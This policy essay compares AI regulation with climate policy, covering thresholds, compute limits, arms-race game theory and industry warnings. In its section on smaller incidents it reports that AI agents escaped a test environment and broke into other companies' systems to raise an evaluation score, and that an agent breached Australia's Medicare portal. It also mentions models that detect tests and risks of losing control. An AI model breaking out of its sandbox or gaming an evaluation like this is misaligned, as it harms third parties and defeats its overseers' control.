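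Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, likened an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A chain reaction has a threshold, and physicists could measure how close they were to it. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they used neutron readings to estimate when it would go critical. AI developers can measure how much their models speed up research, but they have no comparable way to calculate when that process would escape control.

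Better science could narrow the uncertainty, but partial progress might not help much. In the experiment, no group avoided catastrophe with certainty even when the range was reduced from 100 chips to 30. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that early signals of a climate tipping point can fail to appear, give false alarms or come too late to act on. Tests of AI have similar weaknesses, and they are also less reliable when models can detect that they are being tested.

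Announcing a precise threshold anyway can create new problems. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how campaigners' use of the 1.5°C goal led many people to see it as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds at different temperatures. The goal helped advocates hold governments to account, but after the first full year above 1.5°C, they had to explain why the cause was not lost. The essay describes the same danger in arguments about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and suggests looking for preparations that would be useful in any of the scenarios.

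The threshold therefore does little to stop countries from free-riding, even before counting what a country or company might hope to gain by getting there first. However, free-riding affects treaties more than domestic laws. If an American company could cause the catastrophe, the United States can lower its own risk by regulating that company, whatever other countries do. The number of countries also matters, because in Barrett's model a treaty among three or fewer can achieve full cooperation even without a threshold.

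### Climate has tipping points, and AI harm can build up

The two fields differ less sharply than the definitions suggest. Part of the climate system could pass a tipping point, beyond which a change continues by itself. As a large ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer and the ice melts faster. Barrett cites research that places a critical level of carbon dioxide for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million. Losing Greenland's ice would raise the sea by an estimated 2 to 7 metres over a period of 300 to more than 1,000 years.

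Carbon dioxide passed 350 parts per million around 1988, the year of Hansen's testimony, and is now above 420. On these figures, the world has spent almost four decades inside the danger range, and nobody knows whether it has already crossed the threshold. Governments have behaved much like the students with the widest range, making pledges and then falling short of them. Climate policy is therefore one case in which an uncertain threshold came with a long lag.

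Harm from AI may also build up gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes decisive risks, in which an advanced system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risks. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, gradually weaken institutions until a shock they could once have absorbed causes a sudden collapse. Accumulative risk therefore involves both gradual build-up and a threshold.

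*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how harm could build up without any sudden event. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of those roles, that dependence weakens. For instance, a state that raises most of its revenue from automated companies has less need to keep its citizens content. Each replacement may be cheaper or better, so nobody has a strong reason to refuse it, yet people could permanently lose their influence over the future as the replacements add up.

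Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if voters noticed the change, they would be losing the economic and political leverage they need to reverse it. This is plausible but still a projection, and the speed of the loss depends on how quickly organisations hand over decisions as well as tasks. If they are right, AI policy could lag much as climate policy did, because the harm would be diffuse, each step would bring benefits, and there would be no obvious moment for an emergency law. Any point of no return would also be as hard to see as the Greenland ice sheet's.

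Misuse can follow either pattern. Victims of cyberattacks can count their losses, which grow with the number of attacks, so lawmakers have a record to respond to. An engineered pandemic could do almost all of its damage in one event. A single law on "AI risk" therefore has to cover some harms that come with much more warning than others.

### Do smaller incidents make governments act?

Smaller failures might still come before a threshold harm, and they could give politicians the visible evidence they lack during the quiet years in the toy example. Two breaches by OpenAI's agents, disclosed in July and September 2026, are the best test of this so far.

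On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that about 700 of roughly 10,000 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

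Lieu and Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July, within days of the disclosure, which suggests that they had prepared much of it beforehand. The bill would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and would fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That is far more than the $1 million fines in California and New York.

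In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents, which would be voluntary for most organisations. American officials were urging other G20 governments that same week to take a hands-off approach to AI (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). Senators from both parties also demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

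None of the bills has become law. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked a kill-switch bill from John Kennedy, a fellow Republican (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). By the end of the month the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In late November Lieu's bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. By then four months had passed since the disclosure, slightly longer than METR's estimate of how long AI time horizons take to double.

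The breach had strengthened the evidence of danger, but it had not been enough because it had not removed the fear that other countries would free-ride on American restraint. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told senators that "these are our warning shots". Several accepted that the danger was real but worried about losing ground to China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". But Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government would let rogue agents run free when it restricts the internet so heavily, Liu reports.

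The breach was also easy to play down, since it began in a test and caused little lasting damage. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, argued that AI systems could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead of a kill switch. Minor incidents can also make people complacent. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people who knew about a near miss tended to make riskier choices than those who did not, apparently because they took the escape as a sign of safety.

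*Notes from the other existential risk* had expected something like this. It notes that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to action in proportion to the problem. Drawing on the writer Roman Krznaric, it argues that a crisis produces rapid change only when there are also a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old arrangements. By this account, AI policy has the ideas but lacks a broad movement. The essay has been right so far about federal law, but it was too pessimistic in expecting attention to fade once the news cycle moved on, because AI was still an issue in the November elections.

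Even if Congress acted, the resulting law might not cover the event that prompted it. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the July breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to report models that deceive their developers has a similar exception for tests. These exceptions make sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but loss of control could well begin with an experiment that spreads beyond it.

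Australia's government has gone further. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that within days ministers were considering mandatory reporting of such breaches. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament in October.

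On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. One was to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, had described the breach's direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

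A small incident can therefore lead a government to act quickly in the right conditions. Australia was already preparing national AI standards, which ministers could strengthen. The breach affected a public service that almost every voter uses, and the company responsible was foreign. Australia has less to lose from regulating it than the United States, where the leading developers employ people, pay taxes and compete with China. The plan still has to become law, and the new rules may start in 2027. An Australian regulator could then penalise OpenAI for what its agents do in Australia, but would have much less power over what the company trains in California.

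## Are a few AI developers easier to regulate than the world's emitters?

Only a few companies develop frontier AI models, and only a few governments can control how they train them. Carbon dioxide comes from billions of people who drive, heat their homes and buy things made with coal power. AI policy should move faster if the number of sources slowed climate policy, but the climate record gives that explanation limited support, because a fairly short list of companies extracts most of the world's fossil fuel and governments still took decades to limit its use.

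### The case for AI being easier

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line reading of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. OpenAI wanted private firms to assess the models, but Khan suggests that with so few developers, the government might do this faster and more independently.

The supply chain is narrow too. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, need grid connections and show up in satellite images, so a developer would struggle to hide one. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so those two governments could regulate most of the industry without waiting for other countries.

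The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to take effect because 55 parties had to ratify it first, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. An AI treaty between two countries would need two ratifications, and Barrett's model suggests that a group that small could cooperate fully.

### A short list of fuel producers

Heede (2013), in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*, attributed emissions to producers instead of countries. He collected production records going back to 1854 for the largest oil, gas, coal and cement producers, subtracted fuel that ended up in products such as plastics and asphalt, and calculated the emissions from the rest. He traced 63 percent of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emitted between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers: 50 investor-owned companies, 31 state-owned companies and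 9 governments of current or former centrally planned economies.

InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* links 178 producers to 70 percent of the carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels and cement since 1750. Thirty-two companies accounted for more than half of the emissions in 2024, down from 38 five years earlier.

Governments could therefore have regulated carbon through a manageable number of businesses. In *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (2009), Gilbert Metcalf and David Weisbach calculated that the United States could tax 80 percent of its emissions by collecting from fewer than 3,000 taxpayers, mostly at mines, refineries and gas processors, but the country has no such tax. Having few taxpayers makes a tax cheap to collect, but millions of people would still pay higher prices because of it. Almost 90 percent of the emissions in InfluenceMap's database come from customers burning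 the fuel, not from the companies' own operations.

Governments own many of the producers they would have to restrain. State-owned companies accounted for more than half of emissions in 2024, and the ten largest emitters were all wholly or mostly state-owned. At the UN climate conference in November 2025, an EU-led group of over 80 countries proposed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. InfluenceMap reports that opposition from countries such as Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India blocked it. Those four governments control four of the five largest producers.

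The leading American AI developers are private companies, so the US government would not be regulating a business it owns, as governments with state oil companies must. It still has a weaker version of the same conflict of interest, because it wants the developers' technology for its armed forces and their taxes for its budget. AI looks easier to regulate on this count, but the example of the fuel producers shows that having only a few companies to regulate isn't enough to produce a law.

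### Why a few companies can be hard to regulate

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $50 each. The public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has reason to spend up to $2 billion to stop it, while no citizen has reason to spend even $50 to support it. One person's effort would hardly change the result, and everyone gets the benefit whether or not they helped. The companies can also tell when one of them isn't contributing, which is impossible in a group of 300 million.

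Fossil fuel producers fit Olson's theory well. Heede notes that energy companies have strong financial incentives to sell the reserves they own and to oppose efforts to keep them in the ground. The small number of AI developers should help an agency enforce a law, but under Olson's theory it should also help the companies stop the law from passing. In August 2025 a few technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, with more than $100 million in commitments. Few citizens' groups could raise that much so quickly. But the developers do not all want the same thing, and Anthropic backed several of the state laws.

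How much this matters depends on whether domestic opposition or free-riding did more to hold climate policy back. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that domestic opposition did. They find that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty deals with free-riding. Europe, for example, opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after the United States rejected Kyoto. They see climate politics mainly as a fight within each country between those who would lose from a policy and those who would gain. They add that much of the evidence for free-riding fits this explanation equally well. For example, when the US Senate voted unanimously in 1997 against a treaty that exempted developing countries, senators may have feared Chinese free-riding or been protecting coal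 and car companies at home.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in the same journal with *Comment*. They say Aklin and Mildenberger treat it as a sign of free-riding when countries match each other's policies and when none acts without a formal agreement. Barrett's model, a standard free-riding model, predicts neither pattern, because each country makes a small cut whatever the others do. Europe's decision to go ahead is therefore compatible with free-riding, which could also explain why so many governments acted but did too little.

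Aklin and Mildenberger's argument still weakens the case that free-riding contributed as much to the 26-year delay as cost and opposition did. If they are right, AI policy will depend mostly on who loses from it at home. Rivalry with China would then matter more as an argument companies can use in Washington than as a real obstacle.

### How compute thresholds erode

Most of the laws passed so far on frontier developers define them partly by the amount of computation used to train their models. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations (6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³). California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU set its at 10²⁵.

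Compute is a sensible trigger for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a regulator can check it against purchases of chips and electricity, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. But lawmakers care about what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to give each model a single capability score, *C*. Among models built with the same methods, the score rises with the logarithm of training compute, *F*:

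*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* reflects the quality of the methods. *k* averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year for the best models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The range around that figure runs from no improvement to a factor of 50, mostly because the three Llama families gave such different values of *k*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute required halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The table shows how each rate would reduce the compute needed for a capability that first takes 10²⁶ operations. The last column assumes Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, running for 90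 days at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Years later | Operations needed (2.7-fold yearly gain) | Operations needed (sixfold yearly gain) | H100 chips needed (sixfold yearly gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

At the faster rate, a capability that once needed one of the world's larger data centres would fit in a modest commercial one two years later. The short list of developers therefore includes only those who can build the newest models. Many more companies can build what was new two years ago, and if a model was dangerous then, its equivalent is still dangerous now unless defences have improved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more computing power to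 detect the same capability. Better chips add to the problem, since the computing a dollar buys grows roughly 1.3-fold each year.

The thresholds have become much harder to defend on the grounds that they are meant for the newest models and that those models keep using more compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

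California's law may still apply to Anthropic, because it covers any company that has trained at least one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guessed that the strongest Claude models were still above it. But some duties apply to each model separately, such as the report that California requires when a developer releases one, and a model trained below the threshold would avoid those. backslashN, a pseudonymous forum writer, called the disclosure bad news for most proposed treaties that rely on verifying compute. The commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities turn out to need, which nobody outside the companies knows.

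Legislators could lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, 机器之心 reports. At a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold reduction would offset about 15 months of gains (ln 10/ln 6 years), or 28 months at the slower rate. The legislature would soon have to act again unless it let someone else adjust the figure. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and designate a model that falls below it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

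Replacing compute with a better measure is difficult. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. But o3 was more capable, scoring 149 on Anthropic's capability index to GPT-4.5's 137.

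The law could instead cover any developer above a certain size, regardless of how much compute its models use. The state laws already have a size test of $500 million in revenue, but it applies only to developers that also meet the compute threshold. Spending on research would be a better test than revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 to build safe superintelligent AI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it to run experiments and produce training data. A company's total computing budget is therefore harder to shrink than any one training run.

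### Open weights and distillation

Open-weight models, like gains in efficiency, increase the number of parties a regulator has to oversee. Some companies publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then cannot recall the model or stop users from removing its safeguards. A regulator could inspect the model before release, but would afterwards have to oversee everyone with a copy and enough hardware to run it.

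A weaker model can also learn from a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using its R1 model to prepare 800,000 examples and training smaller models on them. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, solved 47 percent. Compute thresholds are poorly suited to distillation, because training the smaller model takes far less computation than training the model it learns from.

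Fossil fuels cannot be copied in this way. A company cannot produce oil by studying a competitor's, and a barrel burned in one country is not available in another. The AI industry is more concentrated than the fuel industry today, but the fuel industry's concentration has lasted for more than a century because it depends on who owns the deposits. Governments that want to take advantage of the small number of AI developers have to act before a dangerous capability spreads, which gives them a reason to hurry that they never had with climate policy.

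### A prize for being first

A country that races ahead on AI may hope for a lasting military advantage or most of the profits from automation, which would be a much larger gain than the money saved by free-riding on climate policy.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, models climate change and AGI as two-player games. Each player can either hold back, by cutting emissions or slowing AI, or go ahead. The table ranks one player's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

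| Outcome | Climate, short term | Climate, long term | AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| You go ahead alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both go ahead | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the short term, the climate and AI games are the same prisoner's dilemma, in which both players get a payoff of 2 when cooperating would have given them 3 each. The post argues that the climate game improves over time. As visible damage accumulates and countries meet repeatedly, polluting becomes less attractive, until each country prefers to limit its emissions if the others do. The post predicts no such improvement with AI, since a leader's advantage may grow and the first to build a sufficiently powerful system might end the contest.

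The post overrates climate policy. After more than three decades of meetings, several governments still blocked the plan to move away from fossil fuels in 2025, and cheaper solar panels probably did more than visible climate damage to make restraint attractive. But the post is right about how large the temptation is, and it adds that the prize doesn't have to be real as long as leaders believe in it.

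It also gives the best reply to its own argument, which is that winning is worth nothing if the winner cannot control the system. A simple calculation shows how much this reply weakens the argument. Suppose a country that wins the race gains *W* and its rival loses the same amount. If one country races alone, it loses control of its system with probability *p*, in which case both countries lose *L*. If both race, they take less care, so the probability rises to *p* + *d*, and each is equally likely to win if control holds. If neither races, both get zero.

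If the rival holds back, racing pays only when

(1 − *p*)*W* > *pL*.

If the rival is already racing, joining in pays when

(1 − *p*)*W* > *dL*.

The second condition is easier to meet whenever *d* is smaller than *p*, because a country that joins late is responsible only for the added risk. The next table uses *W* = 1, *L* = 9 and *d* = 5 percentage points.

| Outcome for one country | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
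|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both race | −0.9 | −2.25 |
| It holds back alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the risk is 5 percent, the two countries face the prisoner's dilemma again. At 20 percent, neither wants to race alone, so mutual restraint can last, much as it can in Barrett's model when countries know where the threshold is. But a country that expects the other to race still does better to race too. Evidence that the technology is dangerous therefore removes the incentive to race for an advantage, but not the incentive to race for fear that the other country will. The evidence also has to convince both governments. If one puts the risk at 20 percent and the other puts it at 5, the second will race and the first will follow.

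Fear stops being a reason to join the race only if competition itself adds enough danger. In the 20 percent case, joining stops being worthwhile once *d* exceeds about 9 percentage points. An increase that large is plausible, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists pressure to release systems before adequate safety testing among the main effects of a race. But nobody has measured either probability, and officials who are unsure of both will probably give more weight to the rival they can see.

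A smaller prize, *W*, would help in both cases. If the leaks described above let rivals distil a model, steal it or download something nearly as good, the winner's lead will not last long and *W* will shrink. Inspections could also help by giving each government evidence that the other is holding back. But they would rely largely on monitoring compute, so the efficiency gains that weaken domestic thresholds would weaken inspections too.

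A race between companies in the same country is easier to stop than a race between countries. An American law would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google equally, so none of them would fall behind the others by obeying it. Climate policy had this advantage too, because a national carbon price treats competing domestic steelmakers alike. Fear of foreign competitors would remain. Governments can reduce that fear for steel by taxing carbon-intensive imports, as the EU has begun to do, but a tariff would not protect a country against a rival's military lead in AI.

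### Who pays for restraint

Most people pay something for climate policy and notice the cost. When the French government planned to raise fuel taxes in 2018, drivers in yellow vests blocked roads across the country for weeks, and the government dropped the increase. Oil companies did not need to organise those protests, because rules that raise energy prices create opponents among ordinary voters, who outnumber the companies' shareholders and are harder for politicians to dismiss.

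The direct costs of limits on frontier AI would fall on investors, AI developers and their employees, chip makers and data-centre builders. A typical household's bills would not rise at first. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that a law usually needs a determined advocate or a scandal to pass when its costs are concentrated and its benefits are spread widely. But the companies facing these costs have fewer allies among voters than the oil industry had.

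AI developers may also have less to lose than a coal company facing a phase-out. A developer could still sell its existing models under a limit on training new ones, whereas a coal mine barred from selling coal is worth almost nothing. A developer would have more to lose if its share price depends on investors expecting much better models. Millions of savers hold such shares through their pensions, so the losses would not be limited to a few billionaires.

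Regulation that slows AI could do the most harm to people who would have gained from faster progress, such as patients whose treatment arrives years late. Those patients do not know who they are, and Olson's theory suggests that they will not organise. This makes the regulation easier to enact, but it also makes the harm easier for governments to ignore. Developers, however, have a strong incentive to speak on these patients' behalf.

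The costs of regulation are also likely to spread beyond developers as more businesses rely on AI for routine work and lose money when a rule delays or withdraws a model. AI policy will then come to resemble climate policy, with millions of users on the industry's side. Legislators who wait for better evidence will face more opposition from these users, which is another example of the Collingridge dilemma.

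Some costs would fall on companies that have not reached the frontier yet. Khan points out that mandatory audits and evaluations could add to a start-up's cost of entering the top group, depending on where the threshold lies and who pays for compliance. OpenAI's proposal settles neither point. A company with billions in revenue can afford an audit and may welcome one that keeps competitors out. Such rules could pass quickly because the largest developers accept them, but they would be the rules those developers find least burdensome.

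## Do warnings from inside the industry speed policy or slow it?

Several frontier AI companies spent much of 2026 asking for a federal law that would bind them, and many of the most prominent people who warn about AI build it or pay others to build it. The fossil fuel industry mostly fought limits on carbon, and the best-known climate warnings came from people outside it, such as Charney at a university and Hansen at NASA.

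The difference between AI and climate change in how far warnings came from inside the industry is one of degree. Hinton left Google before he began warning the public, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, works at the University of Montreal. Fossil fuel companies also employed people who understood the danger. Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, but the company went on to emphasise doubt in public.

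Organised opposition was one of the main causes of the lag in climate policy, so an industry that asks for rules should shorten the lag for AI if lawmakers believe the companies and if the rules the companies want would reduce the risk.

### What insiders asked for in 2026

In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, speaking on CNN, compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

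On 28 July employees of rival companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories said the world lacked the tools to pace AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control.

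The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause. Senior figures at the companies also signed the statement, including Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

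The requests became more urgent in September. According to *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew attention to AI safety. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build better AI systems and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

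On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. The government could block training runs and releases. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

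### How Washington responded

The Associated Press reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that neither Trump nor Congress rushed to act after the September essay. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive company in the bipartisan Senate talks, which stalled two weeks later.

The administration responded with a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.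 By signing, the companies that wanted a law helped the administration argue that it didn't need one.

Lawmakers were also tired of the executives giving the warnings. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary", and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said the public could not trust billionaires to keep it safe. Others told Curi (2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*) that executives switched between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*) reported that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. As of 2 December there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

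### When a warning is worth believing

A warning is good evidence of serious danger if the speaker would be unlikely to give it when the danger was not serious. A listener should multiply the odds that the danger is serious by the chance that the speaker would give the warning if it were, divided by the chance that the speaker would give it if it were not. The table uses invented figures and a listener who initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance of serious danger.

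| Speaker | Chance of warning if danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Odds multiplied by | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| Executive who expects to lose from regulation | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |
| Executive who expects to gain from hype or regulation | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 25% |

The same warning from an executive can therefore be much more or much less persuasive than a professor's, depending on what listeners think the executive stands to gain.

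Experiments support the idea that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own apparent interest. In 1966 the psychologist Elaine Walster and colleagues had people read an argument by either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded few readers that courts should have less power, but did about as well as the prosecutor when arguing that they should have more. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) gave Americans corrective information about the scientific consensus on climate change and varied its apparent source. Corrections from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's apparent interest, were the most persuasive, though the size of the effect depended on the reader's party.

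These results don't apply directly to AI companies, because people disagree about whether an AI company gains or loses from a warning, whereas everyone knew which side a criminal or a Republican politician was expected to take. A good experiment would attribute the same warning to an executive, a researcher who had resigned and a university scientist, and tell half of the participants that the executive's company would profit from the proposed rule. It would still measure only survey opinions, so it couldn't show whether the warning changed votes in a committee.

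Insiders also have the advantage of seeing systems nobody else can examine. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. A university researcher could not have known enough to form that view.

Companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their written warnings. Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. These sacrifices are real but small relative to the sums involved. The warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's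 share prospectus is weaker evidence, because investors can sue over omitted risks and lawyers therefore list nearly everything.

### The capture objection

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. He argued that audits and evaluations are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and smaller companies cannot. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $100 million in sales would spend 10 percent.

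The objection is much weaker against a law that exempts small companies. Under the $500 million revenue test that California and New York use, the same $10 million would be at most 2 percent of a covered company's revenue. Sacks also worried about the many small custom models that businesses now build, but a law limited to large developers would mostly not apply to them. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates see this as a gap, especially for models with open weights.

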